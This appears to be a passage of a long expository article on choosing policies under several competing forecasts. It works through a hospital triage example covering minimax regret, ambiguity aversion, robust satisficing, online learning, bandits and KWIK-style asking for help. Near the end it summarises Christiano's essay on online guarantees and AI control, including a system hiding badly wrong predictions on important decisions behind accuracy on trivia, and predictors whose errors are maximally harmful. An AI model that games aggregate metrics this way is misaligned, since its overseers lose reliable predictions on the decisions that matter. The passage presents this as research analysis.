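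Adding an option can have a larger effect. Suppose a consultant offers a procedure that loses 20 points under A and nothing under B. The largest regrets become 9 for the classifier, 6 for the checks, 5.5 for the nurses and 19 for the procedure. A hospital that doesn't draw lots would switch from the checks to the nurses because of a procedure it doesn't intend to use. Someone who wanted the classifier switched off could exploit this by proposing such procedures. The minimax rule doesn't have this weakness, because removing an unchosen option never changes the choice.

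One reply is that the unused option is relevant to regret, which measures how much the hospital loses by not knowing which forecast is accurate. If the hospital knew B was accurate, it could get its loss down to 5.5 while nurses are available, but only to 6 once they are gone. Without the nurses, not knowing adds less to its loss under B, so the hospital can use the classifier more often.

This explains the change but doesn't stop anyone from manipulating the list of options. A hospital can prevent that by fixing its benchmarks in advance, for instance at 1 point for A and 5.5 for B, and measuring every policy against them. Removing the nurses then leaves the lottery at 5/12. But the hospital has to defend the benchmarks, which affect the choice as much as weights would.

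The choice of benchmark matters even when the options stay the same. Fiechtner and Blanchet distinguish "ex-ante" regret, which compares a policy with the best policy for the accurate distribution, from "ex-post" regret, which compares it with the best action in hindsight for each case. If the hospital knew each patient's type, it would use the classifier for familiar patients and nurses for unfamiliar ones, and would lose only 0.275 points under A and 2.475 under B. When regret is measured against those losses, the best lottery uses the classifier for only one patient in 30. Ex-post regret is a poor fit for the hospital because staff who learned which forecast is accurate still wouldn't know which patients are unfamiliar.

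Fiechtner and Blanchet discuss another criticism, that minimax regret decisions can become bolder as the set of distributions grows. They answer that this can be right. A newsvendor with cheap papers and a high selling price has more to lose from ordering too little than too much, so greater doubt about demand can justify a larger order. If ordering too much were the costlier mistake, the same rule would lead to a smaller order.

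### Why the minimax regret forecast is a blend

For forecasts scored by logarithmic loss, minimax regret and Bayesian averaging lead to the same kind of answer. The regret of forecast Q when predictor Pᵢ is accurate is the relative entropy D(Pᵢ‖Q), the extra loss from using Q in place of Pᵢ. As in the game against Nature, the order of moves doesn't matter. Nature can therefore announce weights first, and the forecaster's best reply is the blend M = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ. Nature then chooses the weights that make

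Σᵢ wᵢ D(Pᵢ‖M)

as large as possible, and the blend at those weights is the minimax regret forecast.

In information theory, this sum is the average information that one observation gives about which predictor is accurate. Its maximum is the capacity of a communication channel whose input is the accurate predictor and whose output is the observation. Engineers therefore call the result the redundancy-capacity theorem, where redundancy means the extra length of a code built on the wrong distribution. *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy* (Haussler, 1996) extends the theorem to very general sets of distributions and shows that some minimax forecast is always a blend or a limit of blends.

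At the hospital, the weights are about 0.56 on A and 0.44 on B, which gives a forecast of 22.7 per cent unfamiliar patients. Its regret is 0.174 bits per patient whichever forecast is accurate. An even blend has a regret of 0.21 bits if A is accurate and 0.14 if B is. Applying the minimax rule to the loss itself would give forecast B alone, with a regret of 0.59 bits if A is accurate. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, explain that the minimax forecast under logarithmic loss is the blend with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. Here that is B, because it is closest to an even split, so the noisiest predictor determines the forecast, as it did with the coins.

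Grünwald and Dawid also prove that the optimal weights are positive only for predictors under which the regret is at its maximum. Suppose a third team forecasts 20 per cent unfamiliar patients. If that team is right, the 22.7 per cent forecast has a regret of 0.003 bits, which is below the maximum, so the team gets no weight. Ten more teams with similar forecasts would also get none, whereas weighting all the teams equally would move the blend towards their forecasts.

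The theorem also covers sequences of observations. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) restates the result that, for a smooth family of distributions with k adjustable parameters, the regret per observation over N observations behaves like k log N/(2N). With one parameter and 1,000 observations, the total regret is about 5 bits. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) extends the theorem to a forecaster who sees a batch of data before predicting. The best forecast is still a blend, with weights that depend on the batch.

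Grünwald and Dawid show that a policy is Bayesian for given weights whether we score it by loss or by regret, so the connection with averaging holds for other losses too. But under other losses, the weights may not determine a single best policy. In the hospital example, the least favourable weights for regret are equal, and at those weights the classifier, the checks and every lottery between them are equally good. Under logarithmic loss, each set of weights has only one best forecast, so finding the least favourable weights is enough to determine the forecast.

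### Capping the worst loss

The managers may have weights that they trust only partly. Since every undominated policy is Bayesian for some weight on A, any sensible compromise between averaging at w = 0.7 and the minimax rule means using a weight below 0.7. The remaining rules differ in how they set that weight.

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed the simplest compromise in 1952. Choose the policy that minimises

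Σᵢ wᵢ L(π, Pᵢ) subject to L(π, Pᵢ) ≤ C for every i,

where C is a cap on the expected loss. Suppose the hospital sets the cap at 6.5 points. The classifier alone would lose 9 points under B, but a lottery that uses it with probability 1/6 and the checks with probability 5/6 loses exactly 6.5. Its average loss is 4.4 points, compared with 4.6 for the checks alone.

The cap cannot be lower than the minimax guarantee of 5.5, where the rule chooses the nurses. Raising the cap from 5.5 to 6 lowers the average loss by 0.9, from 5.5 to 4.6. Raising it from 6 to 9 lowers the average loss by only 0.4 per point, from 4.6 to 3.4. A planner can plot the average loss against the cap before choosing one, and may find that a slightly weaker guarantee gives a much lower average loss.

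The cap is in the same units as the losses, so something outside the forecasts can determine it, such as the harm at which a regulator would close the ward. If no such limit exists, the managers can instead say how far they trust their weights. They would then minimise

(1 − ε) × average loss + ε × worst loss,

where ε is their degree of distrust. For w = 0.7, this picks the classifier when ε is below 2/7, the checks when it is between 2/7 and 9/14, and the nurses above that. Either version protects against wrong weights only as far as the cap or the distrust allows, but the cap holds under every predictor on the list.

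### The exponential rule and smooth ambiguity aversion

A cap has no effect until a policy reaches it. The exponential rule, which economists call the multiplier rule and associate with Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, penalises high losses gradually. It minimises

V(π) = (1/θ) log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(θ L(π, Pᵢ)),

where θ is a positive number and log is the natural logarithm. As θ approaches zero, V approaches the average loss, and as θ grows, V approaches the worst loss. The table gives V for the fixed options at w = 0.7.

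| θ | Classifier | Checks | Nurses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 | Classifier |
| 1 | 7.80 | 5.07 | 5.5 | Checks |
| 3 | 8.60 | 5.60 | 5.5 | Nurses |

The choice changes at θ of about 0.17 and again at about 2.4. If the hospital can randomize between options, the policy changes more gradually. At θ = 3, for example, the best policy uses the nurses about two-thirds of the time and the checks otherwise.

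The same rule describes a game in which Nature may change the weights but pays for doing so:

V(π) = max over v of [Σᵢ vᵢ L(π, Pᵢ) − (1/θ) D(v‖w)].

Here v is Nature's set of weights, and D(v‖w) grows as v moves away from the managers' weights w. Nature's best reply makes vᵢ proportional to wᵢ exp(θ L(π, Pᵢ)), the exponential update used in multiplicative weights. For the checks at θ = 1, this reply lowers A's weight from 0.7 to 0.24.

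The rule also gives a guarantee under the accurate predictor. Since the sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as any one of its terms,

L(π, Pᵢ) ≤ V(π) + log(1/wᵢ)/θ.

For the checks at θ = 1, this limits the loss under B to 6.27 points, and the actual loss is 6. Bayesian averaging has a similar guarantee, but it multiplies the average loss by 1/w, which here gives a limit of 15.3. Unlike the Bayesian guarantee, the exponential one still holds when losses can be negative, because exponentials are always positive.

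This guarantee suggests a way to set θ. If the managers want the limit on the loss under B to be at most half a point above V, they need log(1/0.3)/θ ≤ 0.5, so θ must be at least 2.4. This value depends on the units of loss. If the hospital recorded losses in tenths of a point, every loss would be ten times larger and the required θ would be ten times smaller.

The exponential is one of many curves that could do this job. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced the general version, smooth ambiguity aversion, in 2005. In terms of losses, it minimises

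Σᵢ wᵢ φ(L(π, Pᵢ)),

where φ is an increasing curve that bends upwards. If φ squares the loss, the scores at w = 0.7 are 25 for the classifier, 22 for the checks and 30.25 for the nurses, so the hospital chooses the checks.

The curve applies to a policy's expected loss under each predictor, not to the harm to each patient. This separates dislike of not knowing the probabilities from dislike of large individual losses. Suppose the hospital knows that 25 per cent of patients are unfamiliar. The classifier's expected loss is 5 points, and its squared score is 25. If the hospital instead gives even odds to A and B, under which the expected losses are 1 and 9, the average loss is still 5, but the score is (1 + 81)/2 = 41.

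The managers can find their φ by answering questions about such cases. One question could be what known loss would be as bad as even odds of an expected loss of 1 or 9. Someone who squares losses would say √41, or about 6.4, while an ordinary Bayesian would say 5. The answers show a person's attitude to doubt but give no evidence about the forecasts, so two managers with the same weights can reasonably choose different policies.

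### Averaging over the worst sampled models

A system with a large collection of models may be able to sample from its beliefs even if nobody can list the weights. The k-of-N rule draws N models, keeps the k under which the policy does worst and averages the losses under those. It chooses the policy for which this figure is lowest on average over many draws:

V(π) = E[(1/k) × (sum of the k largest of N sampled losses)].

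If k equals N, this is Bayesian averaging. If k is much smaller than N, it approaches the minimax rule.

At the hospital, each draw is A with probability 0.7. With k = 1, the rule counts the loss under A only if all N draws are A, because every option does at least as well under A as under B. The weight on A therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.7ᴺ, which is 0.49 for N = 2, 0.34 for N = 3 and 0.24 for N = 4. The hospital uses the classifier when N is 1, the checks when N is 2 or 3, and the nurses when N is 4 or more.

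When N is large, only the ratio k/N matters, and the rule averages over the worst k/N of the probability. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk. If the ratio is one half, the worst half consists of all of B's 0.3 and 0.2 from A. The weight on A is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the hospital chooses the checks.

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on a system that saw images of handwritten digits. The system earned 1 point for naming the digit correctly and nothing for a mistake, but it could also ask for help, which always earned 0.25. The researchers trained many neural networks to predict these rewards, each starting from different random settings. The networks agreed on digits but could disagree on unfamiliar images, so each served as one sampled model. The researchers then showed the system pictures of clothing and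 letters, which it had never seen.

With k = 1 and N = 20, the system asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothing pictures and 68 per cent of the letters when it computed a separate policy for each picture. These rates were 46 and 69 times those of a baseline that followed a single network's predictions. The letters it did not ask about, such as "o" and "s", usually resembled digits. It asked about fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary digits, and all the policies classified at least 96.9 per cent of digits correctly.

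When the system instead computed one policy for the whole collection of pictures, it asked for help with at most 29 per cent of the clothing and 6 per cent of the letters. The k worst models were then the worst on average over all the pictures, and a model that is badly wrong about one boot may be right about the next. This version is closer to the accuracy guarantee, under which the same predictor is accurate in every case. The higher help rates come from letting Nature choose a new model for each picture.

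The rule also depends on how well the models have learned the safe option. With only 1 per cent of the training images and noisy rewards, lowering k did not make the system more cautious, because the networks had not learned that asking for help is always rewarded. Mohammedalamen and colleagues let the practitioner choose k and N, since some applications need more caution than others.

### Robust satisficing

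Robust satisficing starts from a loss that the decision-maker is willing to accept. The planner names a target τ and a reference forecast P₀, then looks for the policy whose loss rises above the target most slowly as the truth moves away from P₀. In symbols, it finds the policy π with the smallest number k such that

L(π, P) ≤ τ + k d(P, P₀) for every distribution P,

where d is a measure of distance. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, follow the method's inventors in calling the smallest k the fragility. Unlike a cap on the worst loss, the condition covers every distribution, including ones that no predictor gave, but it allows the loss to grow with the distance.

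For the hospital, let P₀ be the blend at w = 0.7, in which 17 per cent of patients are unfamiliar, and let the distance be the difference in that share. A policy must meet the target τ if the blend is accurate, so τ = 5 rules out the nurses, who lose 5.5 points. The classifier's fragility is about 18, because its loss would reach 20 if every patient were unfamiliar. The checks have a fragility of about 4.5, so the hospital chooses them among the fixed options. With a target between 3.4 and 4.6, only the classifier qualifies. With a target of 5.5 or more, the nurses qualify and have a fragility of zero. A more relaxed target therefore leads to a more cautious policy, because the hospital can give up some performance under the blend to gain protection if the blend is wrong.

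Li and colleagues compare robust satisficing with the minimax rule over a neighbourhood of radius r around the training data. In their simplest example, a decision x between 0 and 1 has a loss of |1 − xz|, and z was always 1 in training. For any r below 1, the minimax rule gives x = 1, the same decision a planner who ignored robustness would make. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6, which sets the target loss 0.6 above the best training loss, gives x = 0.4. The loss from x = 0.4 is 0.6 if z stays at 1 and 0.2 if z rises to 2, compared with 0 and 1 for x = 1.

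What the planner knows about the change in conditions determines which rule has the better guarantee. If the planner knows how far the test distribution lies from the training distribution but not in which direction, the minimax rule has the lower upper bound on regret, apart from sampling error. This is because the planner can set r to the known distance, so that the neighbourhood includes the test distribution. If the planner knows the direction but seriously underestimates the distance, robust satisficing has the lower bound, because its protection doesn't stop at a boundary. If the estimate is correct or too high, neither rule has the lower bound in general.

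A lower bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in an inventory problem where demand was rising by an uncertain amount. When early stock was cheap compared with emergency orders, robust satisficing cost less in total than the minimax rule if the planner greatly underestimated the rise. This advantage shrank as early stock became more expensive, and robust satisficing eventually cost more than minimax when the planner overestimated the rise.

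## What changes when outcomes reveal which predictor is right?

The rules so far are for choosing a policy once and keeping it. But a hospital sorts patients every day, and the patients who come in are evidence about which forecast is accurate. Suppose nurses sort the first 20 patients, and staff learn afterwards which of them were unfamiliar. On average, one patient will be unfamiliar if forecast A is accurate, and nine will be if forecast B is. A count of exactly one is about 3,600 times as probable under A as under B, and a count of exactly nine is about 950,000 times as probable under B as under A.

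The hospital could therefore switch to the classifier if at most four of the 20 were unfamiliar, and otherwise keep the nurses. If patients arrive independently, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of picking the wrong policy under A and a 1.9 per cent chance under B. The table gives the total regret over 1,000 patients.

| Plan | Total regret if A is accurate | Total regret if B is accurate |
|---|---|---|
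| Nurses throughout | 4,500 | 0 |
| Best fixed lottery | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Nurses for 20 patients, then decide | 101 | 65 |

Most of the 101 points come from using nurses for the first 20 patients when the classifier would have been better. If the hospital kept counting and always acted on the more likely forecast, its total regret would stay below a fixed limit no matter how many patients came, because the chance of following the wrong forecast shrinks exponentially as patients accumulate.

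Yet the minimax rule, applied to total loss, would keep the nurses for all 1,000 patients. Evidence greatly reduces the hospital's regret but cannot improve its guarantee. This is because the nurses already have the smallest possible loss under B, and a plan that might switch to the classifier risks losing more.

### Planning for evidence that has not arrived

In other problems, evidence does improve the guarantee. Suppose there are two predictors, E and F, and three actions, whose payoffs are benefits rather than losses. The first action is worth 5 if E is accurate and 0 if F is, and the second has the reverse payoffs. The third is worth 3 either way. A coin toss between the first two guarantees only 2.5 on average, so the minimax choice is the third action, which guarantees 3.

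Now suppose that before acting, the decision-maker will see a signal that points to the accurate predictor 75 per cent of the time, whichever predictor that is. The decision-maker can choose a policy in advance that assigns an action to each signal. Taking the first action when the signal points to E and the second when it points to F has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under both predictors. This policy is better than the third action under the minimax rule, and the comparison doesn't require assigning E or F a probability of being right.

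Following the signal is worthwhile whenever it is right more than 60 per cent of the time, since 0.6 × 5 = 3. The majority of three independent signals is right 84 per cent of the time, so following it raises the guarantee to 4.2. Following the majority of nine raises it to about 4.8. As the number of signals grows, the guarantee approaches 5, the value to someone who knows which predictor is accurate.

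The decision-maker has to commit to the policy before seeing the signal. If they applied the minimax rule again after seeing it, with E and F both still possible, they would find that following the signal could yield nothing and would go back to the third action. The dispute over pessimism is partly about whether this reversal is rational.

### When one predictor never makes a mistake

Learning is fastest when the predictors give definite answers and one of them is always right. Suppose eight predictors each label every patient urgent or not urgent, and staff later learn the correct label. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses a method, often called the halving algorithm, that ignores every predictor that has ever been wrong and follows the majority of the rest.

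Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining predictors drop out. The first mistake leaves at most four predictors, the second at most two, and the third only the perfect one. The hospital therefore makes at most three mistakes, however many patients it sees. With n predictors, the limit is log₂ n.

No other method can do much better. Suppose the remaining predictors split evenly on each of three patients, and a fair coin determines which half is right. Any method then has a 50% chance of being wrong about each patient, so it makes 1.5 mistakes on average before only one predictor is left.

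Assuming that one predictor is perfect is much stronger than assuming the accuracy guarantee. Forecast A may be accurate even though it gives only a 5 per cent probability to seeing an unfamiliar patient, so one such patient is no reason to discard it. Bayesian updating lowers a predictor's weight gradually and removes it only if it gave zero probability to what happened. The three-mistake limit corresponds to the limit of log₂ 8 = 3 bits on the Bayesian average's excess logarithmic loss.

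Halving breaks down once every predictor has made a mistake, which the textbook says typically happens quite soon. The weighted majority algorithm avoids this by multiplying a predictor's weight by 1 − ε after each mistake and following the answer with the larger total weight. If the best of n predictors makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most

2m/(1 − ε) + (2/ε) ln n.

With eight predictors, m = 10 and ε = 0.3, the bound is 42 mistakes. It is useful while m is small, but it is always at least twice the best predictor's number of mistakes, so it helps little if even the best predictor is often wrong.

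### Exponential weighting

A learner can keep its total loss much closer to the best predictor's by choosing at random which predictor to follow. If the learner doesn't randomize, an opponent who knows its method can assign a loss of 1 to the predictor it is about to follow and zero to the others. After 1,000 rounds with eight predictors, the learner has lost 1,000, while at least one predictor has lost no more than 125.

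Exponential weighting, or Hedge, uses the same update as Nature in the repeated game, except that a high loss lowers a predictor's weight. In each round, the learner draws a predictor with probability proportional to its weight and acts on its prediction. The learner then multiplies each predictor's weight by exp(−η × that predictor's loss), where η sets the speed of learning.

The proof follows the total weight, which starts at n. If the best predictor loses L* in total, its own weight ends at exp(−ηL*), so the total weight cannot end any lower. When losses lie between 0 and 1, a round in which the learner's expected loss is ℓ lowers the logarithm of the total weight by at least ηℓ − η²/8. Adding up T rounds and rearranging gives

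expected total loss − L* ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the learner slow to drop bad predictors, while a large one makes it overreact to single rounds. The best choice is η = √(8 ln n / T), which limits the regret to

√(T ln n / 2).

With eight predictors and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.13, so a predictor keeps 88 per cent of its weight after a loss of 1. The regret is at most about 32, or 0.032 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, the limit rises to about 322, but falls to 0.003 per round. The number of predictors matters much less, since increasing it from eight to 8,000 only raises the limit over 1,000 rounds from 32 to 67.

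Published versions of the bound differ by constant factors. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives √(2T ln n), which is 64 in the same example. A learner that doesn't know T in advance can lower η over time, and *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) gives a limit of 4√(T ln n), or 182, for such a method. For some losses, the limit on regret does not depend on the number of rounds. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives a limit of (ln n)/η for these losses, treating the initial weights as a prior and the updated weights as a posterior. Under logarithmic loss with η = 1, the method is ordinary Bayesian updating.

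The bound of √(T ln n / 2) holds when losses stay between 0 and 1 and the learner sees every predictor's loss after each round. It holds even if no predictor is accurate and future patients differ from past ones. However, it limits regret only relative to the single predictor with the best record. If all eight predictors are poor, the learner may do about as badly as the best of them. If one predictor is guaranteed to be accurate, the benchmark is much better, because acting on that predictor gives the smallest expected loss available.

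Protecting against arbitrary sequences raises the regret bound. The hospital can lose up to 20 points per patient, so for two forecasts and 1,000 patients the bound is 20 × √(1,000 × ln 2 / 2), or about 370 points. The plan that counted 20 patients had a regret of at most 101 points, but that bound assumes patients arrive independently from one of two known distributions.

### When only the chosen action has a visible result

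Exponential weighting needs full feedback, meaning that the learner can work out the loss it would have had from following each predictor's advice. A hospital has full feedback if it runs the classifier silently on every patient and compares the results later. It lacks full feedback when one predictor recommends surgery and another recommends drugs, because each patient's record shows the result of only one treatment.

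In *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on the site Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains that regret grows with the logarithm of the number of options if a learner can evaluate an option without using it. Predicting the next item in a sequence works this way, since every predictor can be scored once the item appears. If the learner has to use an option to evaluate it, regret typically grows in proportion to the number of options, because the learner must try each one.

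Suppose one of n options always succeeds, the others always fail, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. A learner who tries them in random order will fail (n − 1)/2 times on average before finding the one that works. The table compares this with the halving algorithm, which uses each outcome to check every predictor.

| Number of options | Most mistakes with halving | Average failures when trying options one by one |
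|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 511.5 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 524,287.5 |

Learning which predictor is right is easier when many predictors recommend the same few actions, because using an action then tests every predictor that recommended it. The EXP4 algorithm uses this. If it chooses surgery for a quarter of patients, it multiplies each loss it sees from surgery by four and counts surgery's loss as zero for the other patients, so its estimate of surgery's loss is right on average. According to *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015), its regret over T rounds is on the order of √(TK ln N) for N predictors and K actions, provided that one predictor recommends all actions equally. Reaching the same average regret therefore takes about K times as many rounds as with full feedback. The regret still depends on N only through its logarithm, so a hospital with three treatments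 could consult a million predictors with only about 2.6 times the regret of consulting eight.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours, which is a problem when some errors cannot be undone. One alternative is to ask for the answer and accept a penalty for asking.

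Even with full feedback, we cannot tell which of several predictors is right if they disagree only on questions whose answers nobody ever learns, just as the training photographs could not distinguish between the two rules for recognising tanks. Christiano is therefore sceptical of proposals to train a system on questions with known answers and then rely on it to answer the rest.

He also shows why low total regret may not be enough. A system that only has to match human predictors' overall accuracy could predict some trivial detail far better than they do, and so offset completely wrong predictions about the few decisions that matter. He suggests comparing the system with a person who can consult it, since that person would use its help on trivia and ordinary judgement on important decisions. He calls this approach unsatisfying.

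Actions may also change later outcomes. A forecast of traffic congestion can turn out wrong because it leads drivers to take other roads. The bandit textbook describes a case where the second of two actions looks better as long as the learner keeps using the first, but would have looked worse if the learner had always used the second. The usual bound then compares the learner with the action that did best on the outcomes the learner saw, and this comparison may be a poor guide to what another policy would have achieved.

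### Searching a list with several forecasts

In some computing tasks, such as finding an entry in a sorted list, evidence about the predictors arrives during the task. Ordinary binary search compares the target with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it and repeats, so a list of a million entries takes about 20 comparisons. With a forecast of the target's position, the search can start at the forecast's median, the point with half the probability on each side. If the forecast is accurate, the search takes at most H + 1 comparisons on average, where H is the entropy of the position in bits, but a wrong forecast can make the number of comparisons grow in proportion to the length of the list.

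*Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz, Im and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to m forecasts when nobody knows which is best. Suppose three forecasts have their medians at positions 200, 500 and 900. The algorithm finds that the target comes after entry 500 and before entry 900, so it must lie between 501 and 899. This range is on one side of each median, so each forecast has at most half its probability left, including the best one. The algorithm then computes new medians within the range and repeats.

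Each step costs about log m comparisons instead of one. In return, the search narrows at least as fast, step by step, as if the algorithm had known which forecast to use. To guard against error in all the forecasts, it regularly checks the positions near both ends of the remaining range, because a target that a forecast missed by a little will be close to one of those ends. The expected number of comparisons is at most on the order of

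log m × (H + log η),

where η is the average distance by which probability has to move to turn the best forecast into the true distribution. The formula drops log η if η is below 1.

The factor of log m can cancel the benefit. With eight forecasts, each step takes three or four comparisons, so the method beats ordinary search on a list of a million entries only if it finishes within about six steps.

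Dinitz and colleagues ran experiments only on the version with one forecast, so they did not test how many extra comparisons it takes to combine several. They used early records of which users answered questions on three websites to forecast later records. On the AskUbuntu and SuperUser data, their method saved 20 to 25 per cent of comparisons on average. On the StackOverflow data, it needed about 10 per cent more comparisons than a search that relied only on the forecast's medians. In simulations, a modest shift in the data made the median-based search worse than ordinary binary search. Their method, which protects against bad forecasts, deteriorated gradually and became slightly worse than ordinary search only when the shift was very large.

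### Purchases that cannot be undone

In online covering problems, requirements arrive one at a time, and the buyer must meet each one by adding to earlier purchases, which can't be undone. *Online Algorithms with Multiple Predictions* (Anand, Ge and colleagues, 2022) studies a buyer who receives a suggestion from each of k predictors for meeting each requirement. The paper's algorithm buys more of an item if it is cheap, if it contributes a lot to the new requirement and if the suggestions on average recommend a lot of it. Its total cost is at most on the order of log k times that of the best solution that follows one of the suggestions at every step, even if that solution switches between predictors.

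A small example shows why a factor of log k is unavoidable. A hospital can buy whole or partial amounts of eight treatment kits for an infection, at 1 point per whole kit, and its holdings of the kits that still work must always add up to at least one whole kit. In the worst case, each new strain resists the working kit the hospital holds most of. The hospital therefore holds at least 1/8 of the first kit to fail, 1/7 of the second and so on, and ends with all of the last kit. It spends at least 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 = 2.72 points, whereas following the one of its eight advisers who recommended the last kit from the start would have cost 1 point. With k kits, the sum grows like ln k.

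Exponential weighting keeps the loss within a limited amount of the best predictor's, but the bound for covering is a multiple of the best cost. Anand and colleagues explain that covering can't have an additive bound because earlier purchases affect what later steps cost. They also give a version whose cost stays within a constant factor of what the best method without predictions guarantees, even if every suggestion is bad.

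Waiting before an irreversible purchase can give some protection against a bad forecast, even when it is the only one available. In the ski rental problem, a skier can rent for 1 a day or buy for b, without knowing how long the season will last. Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, delay buying until √b days after the best day under the forecast, or 10 days after if skis cost 100. They buy earlier if a season that long is very unlikely under the forecast. The extra cost over the best policy is on the order of √b if the forecast is accurate, and at most on the order of b log b however bad it is. They prove that any method that does as well with an accurate forecast must sometimes lose that much.

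### Following the model that promises the most

Past outcomes can also make an optimistic rule safe on average. Suppose several models each predict the benefits of the available actions and recommend the action with the highest predicted benefit. The optimistic rule follows the model whose recommendation has the largest predicted benefit for each patient. Suppose one model predicts a benefit of 8 from its recommendation for injuries and 2 for rashes, and another predicts the reverse. If the predictions being followed were correct, either model alone would average 5 on an even mix of patients, and the optimistic rule would average 8.

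But choosing the action with the highest predicted value favours overestimates. Suppose two models each recommend an action that is always worth 5, and each independently predicts a value of 4 or 6 with equal probability. Both models are right on average, but the higher of their two predictions averages 5.5.

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, in *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization*, use data to correct this. They take the past cases in which a given model predicted the largest benefit, measure the average gap between its predictions and the outcomes, and shift its predictions by that amount. They make similar corrections for groups of cases in which the model recommended similar actions. Since a correction can change which model predicts the largest benefit, they repeat the process. Each correction lowers the model's squared error, so the process eventually stops. The average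 benefit from following the model with the highest prediction in each case then matches the average predicted benefit, up to a small error, and is at least as large as the average benefit from following the best corrected model.

The comparison is with the corrected models because correcting a model makes its predictions more accurate but can still make its decisions worse, as Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2024) note in the preprint. The method also needs every model's predictions, whereas a second method needs only the actions the models recommend. The second method trains one new model to be right on average within groups of cases defined by the original models' recommendations and its own, and it does at least about as well as each original policy. Both methods outperformed the initial models in controlled numerical experiments, and the first often reached the best possible predictor,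 though more slowly.

Neither method assumes that one model is accurate in every case, so each model can contribute where it does well. Both assume that past cases come from the same distribution as new ones. The hospital could use either method after treating enough of its own patients, but on opening day it would have only the old hospital's records to correct with.

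## Can the system ask for the answer where predictors disagree?

The halving algorithm can make three mistakes before it finds the one perfect predictor among eight. A hospital that cannot accept even one wrongly sorted patient could instead act only when the predictors agree, and otherwise ask a clinician.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds a model of learning on this idea, usually called KWIK. Cases arrive one at a time, possibly in the worst order for the learner. For each one, the learner either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only after an "I don't know". The run fails if any answer is off by more than ε. The learner must keep the probability of failure below δ and the number of "I don't know" outputs below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts. Like the accuracy guarantee, the model assumes that the correct rule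 is on the learner's list.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose n predictors give definite answers and one of them is always right. As in halving, the learner keeps only the predictors that have never been wrong. If they all agree, their answer must be correct, because the perfect predictor is among them. If any two disagree, the learner asks for the correct answer and removes every predictor that was wrong. Each question removes at least one predictor, so the learner asks at most n − 1 questions. With eight predictors, it asks at most seven questions and makes no mistakes.

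The learner needs all seven questions if each time a single predictor disagrees with the rest and turns out to be wrong. The halving algorithm would follow the majority in such cases, but a learner that must never be wrong has to ask, because the one that disagrees could be the perfect predictor.

The gap between the number of questions and the number of mistakes can be far larger. Suppose a patient is urgent only if they have every symptom on some unknown list, drawn from 40 possible symptoms. A learner that guesses "not urgent" when in doubt makes at most 41 mistakes. A learner that must ask whenever it is in doubt can need on the order of 2²⁰ questions, or about a million.

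Other lists have a structure that saves questions. In an example from Li, Littman and Walsh, one of a bar's 20 regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. Over a million groups of regulars could turn up, but there are only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so 379 questions are enough. A few questions can be enough even when the list is infinite. If each symptom adds a fixed but unknown time to an examination, a learner needs at most one question per symptom. From the answers that fever, cough and rash together add 30 minutes and fever alone adds 10, it can calculate that cough and rash together add 20.

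When predictors give probabilities, a single answer no longer proves any of them wrong. Li, Littman and Walsh's method for two predictors answers with the average of their probabilities if these are close enough, and otherwise asks. After each question, it adds to each predictor's score the squared gap between its probability and the result, which counts as 1 or 0. Once it has asked often enough, it drops the predictor with the higher score. For n fixed predictors, the method compares them in pairs and needs on the order of

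(n/ε²) ln(n/δ)

questions. With eight predictors, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 4,000, leaving out constants, instead of seven. The number of questions needed to separate two predictors depends on the square of the gap between them. Forecasts A and B differ by 40 percentage points, and two forecasts that differed by 4 points would take about 100 times as many answers to tell apart.

The hospital can ask fewer questions by choosing ε to suit the decision. If it would treat a patient the same way at any risk between 10 and 30 per cent, it has no reason to ask which figure in that range is right. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* adds that it is hard to prove limits on the number of questions for anything more complicated than a small list of predictors or a class of linear rules.

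### Questions that a malicious predictor could plant

Christiano posed a harder version of the problem. A system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer only one of them. A day goes badly if any prediction is unacceptable. One of the system's predictors is good enough, but the errors of the others may be as harmful as possible.

Asking for the answer to one random question each day is very slow. Suppose the system's total logarithmic loss can exceed the good predictor's by at most 10 bits, the limit for Bayesian averaging when that predictor starts with a weight of about 1/1,000. On a bad day, the system's excess loss is at least 1 bit, but all of it may come from one of the 100,000 questions. A random question then adds only 1/100,000 of a bit to the total on average, so there could be a million bad days before the total reaches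 10 bits. If the system has an explicit list of about 1,000 predictors, it can instead ask each day about the question on which they disagree most, which limits the bad days to about 1,000.

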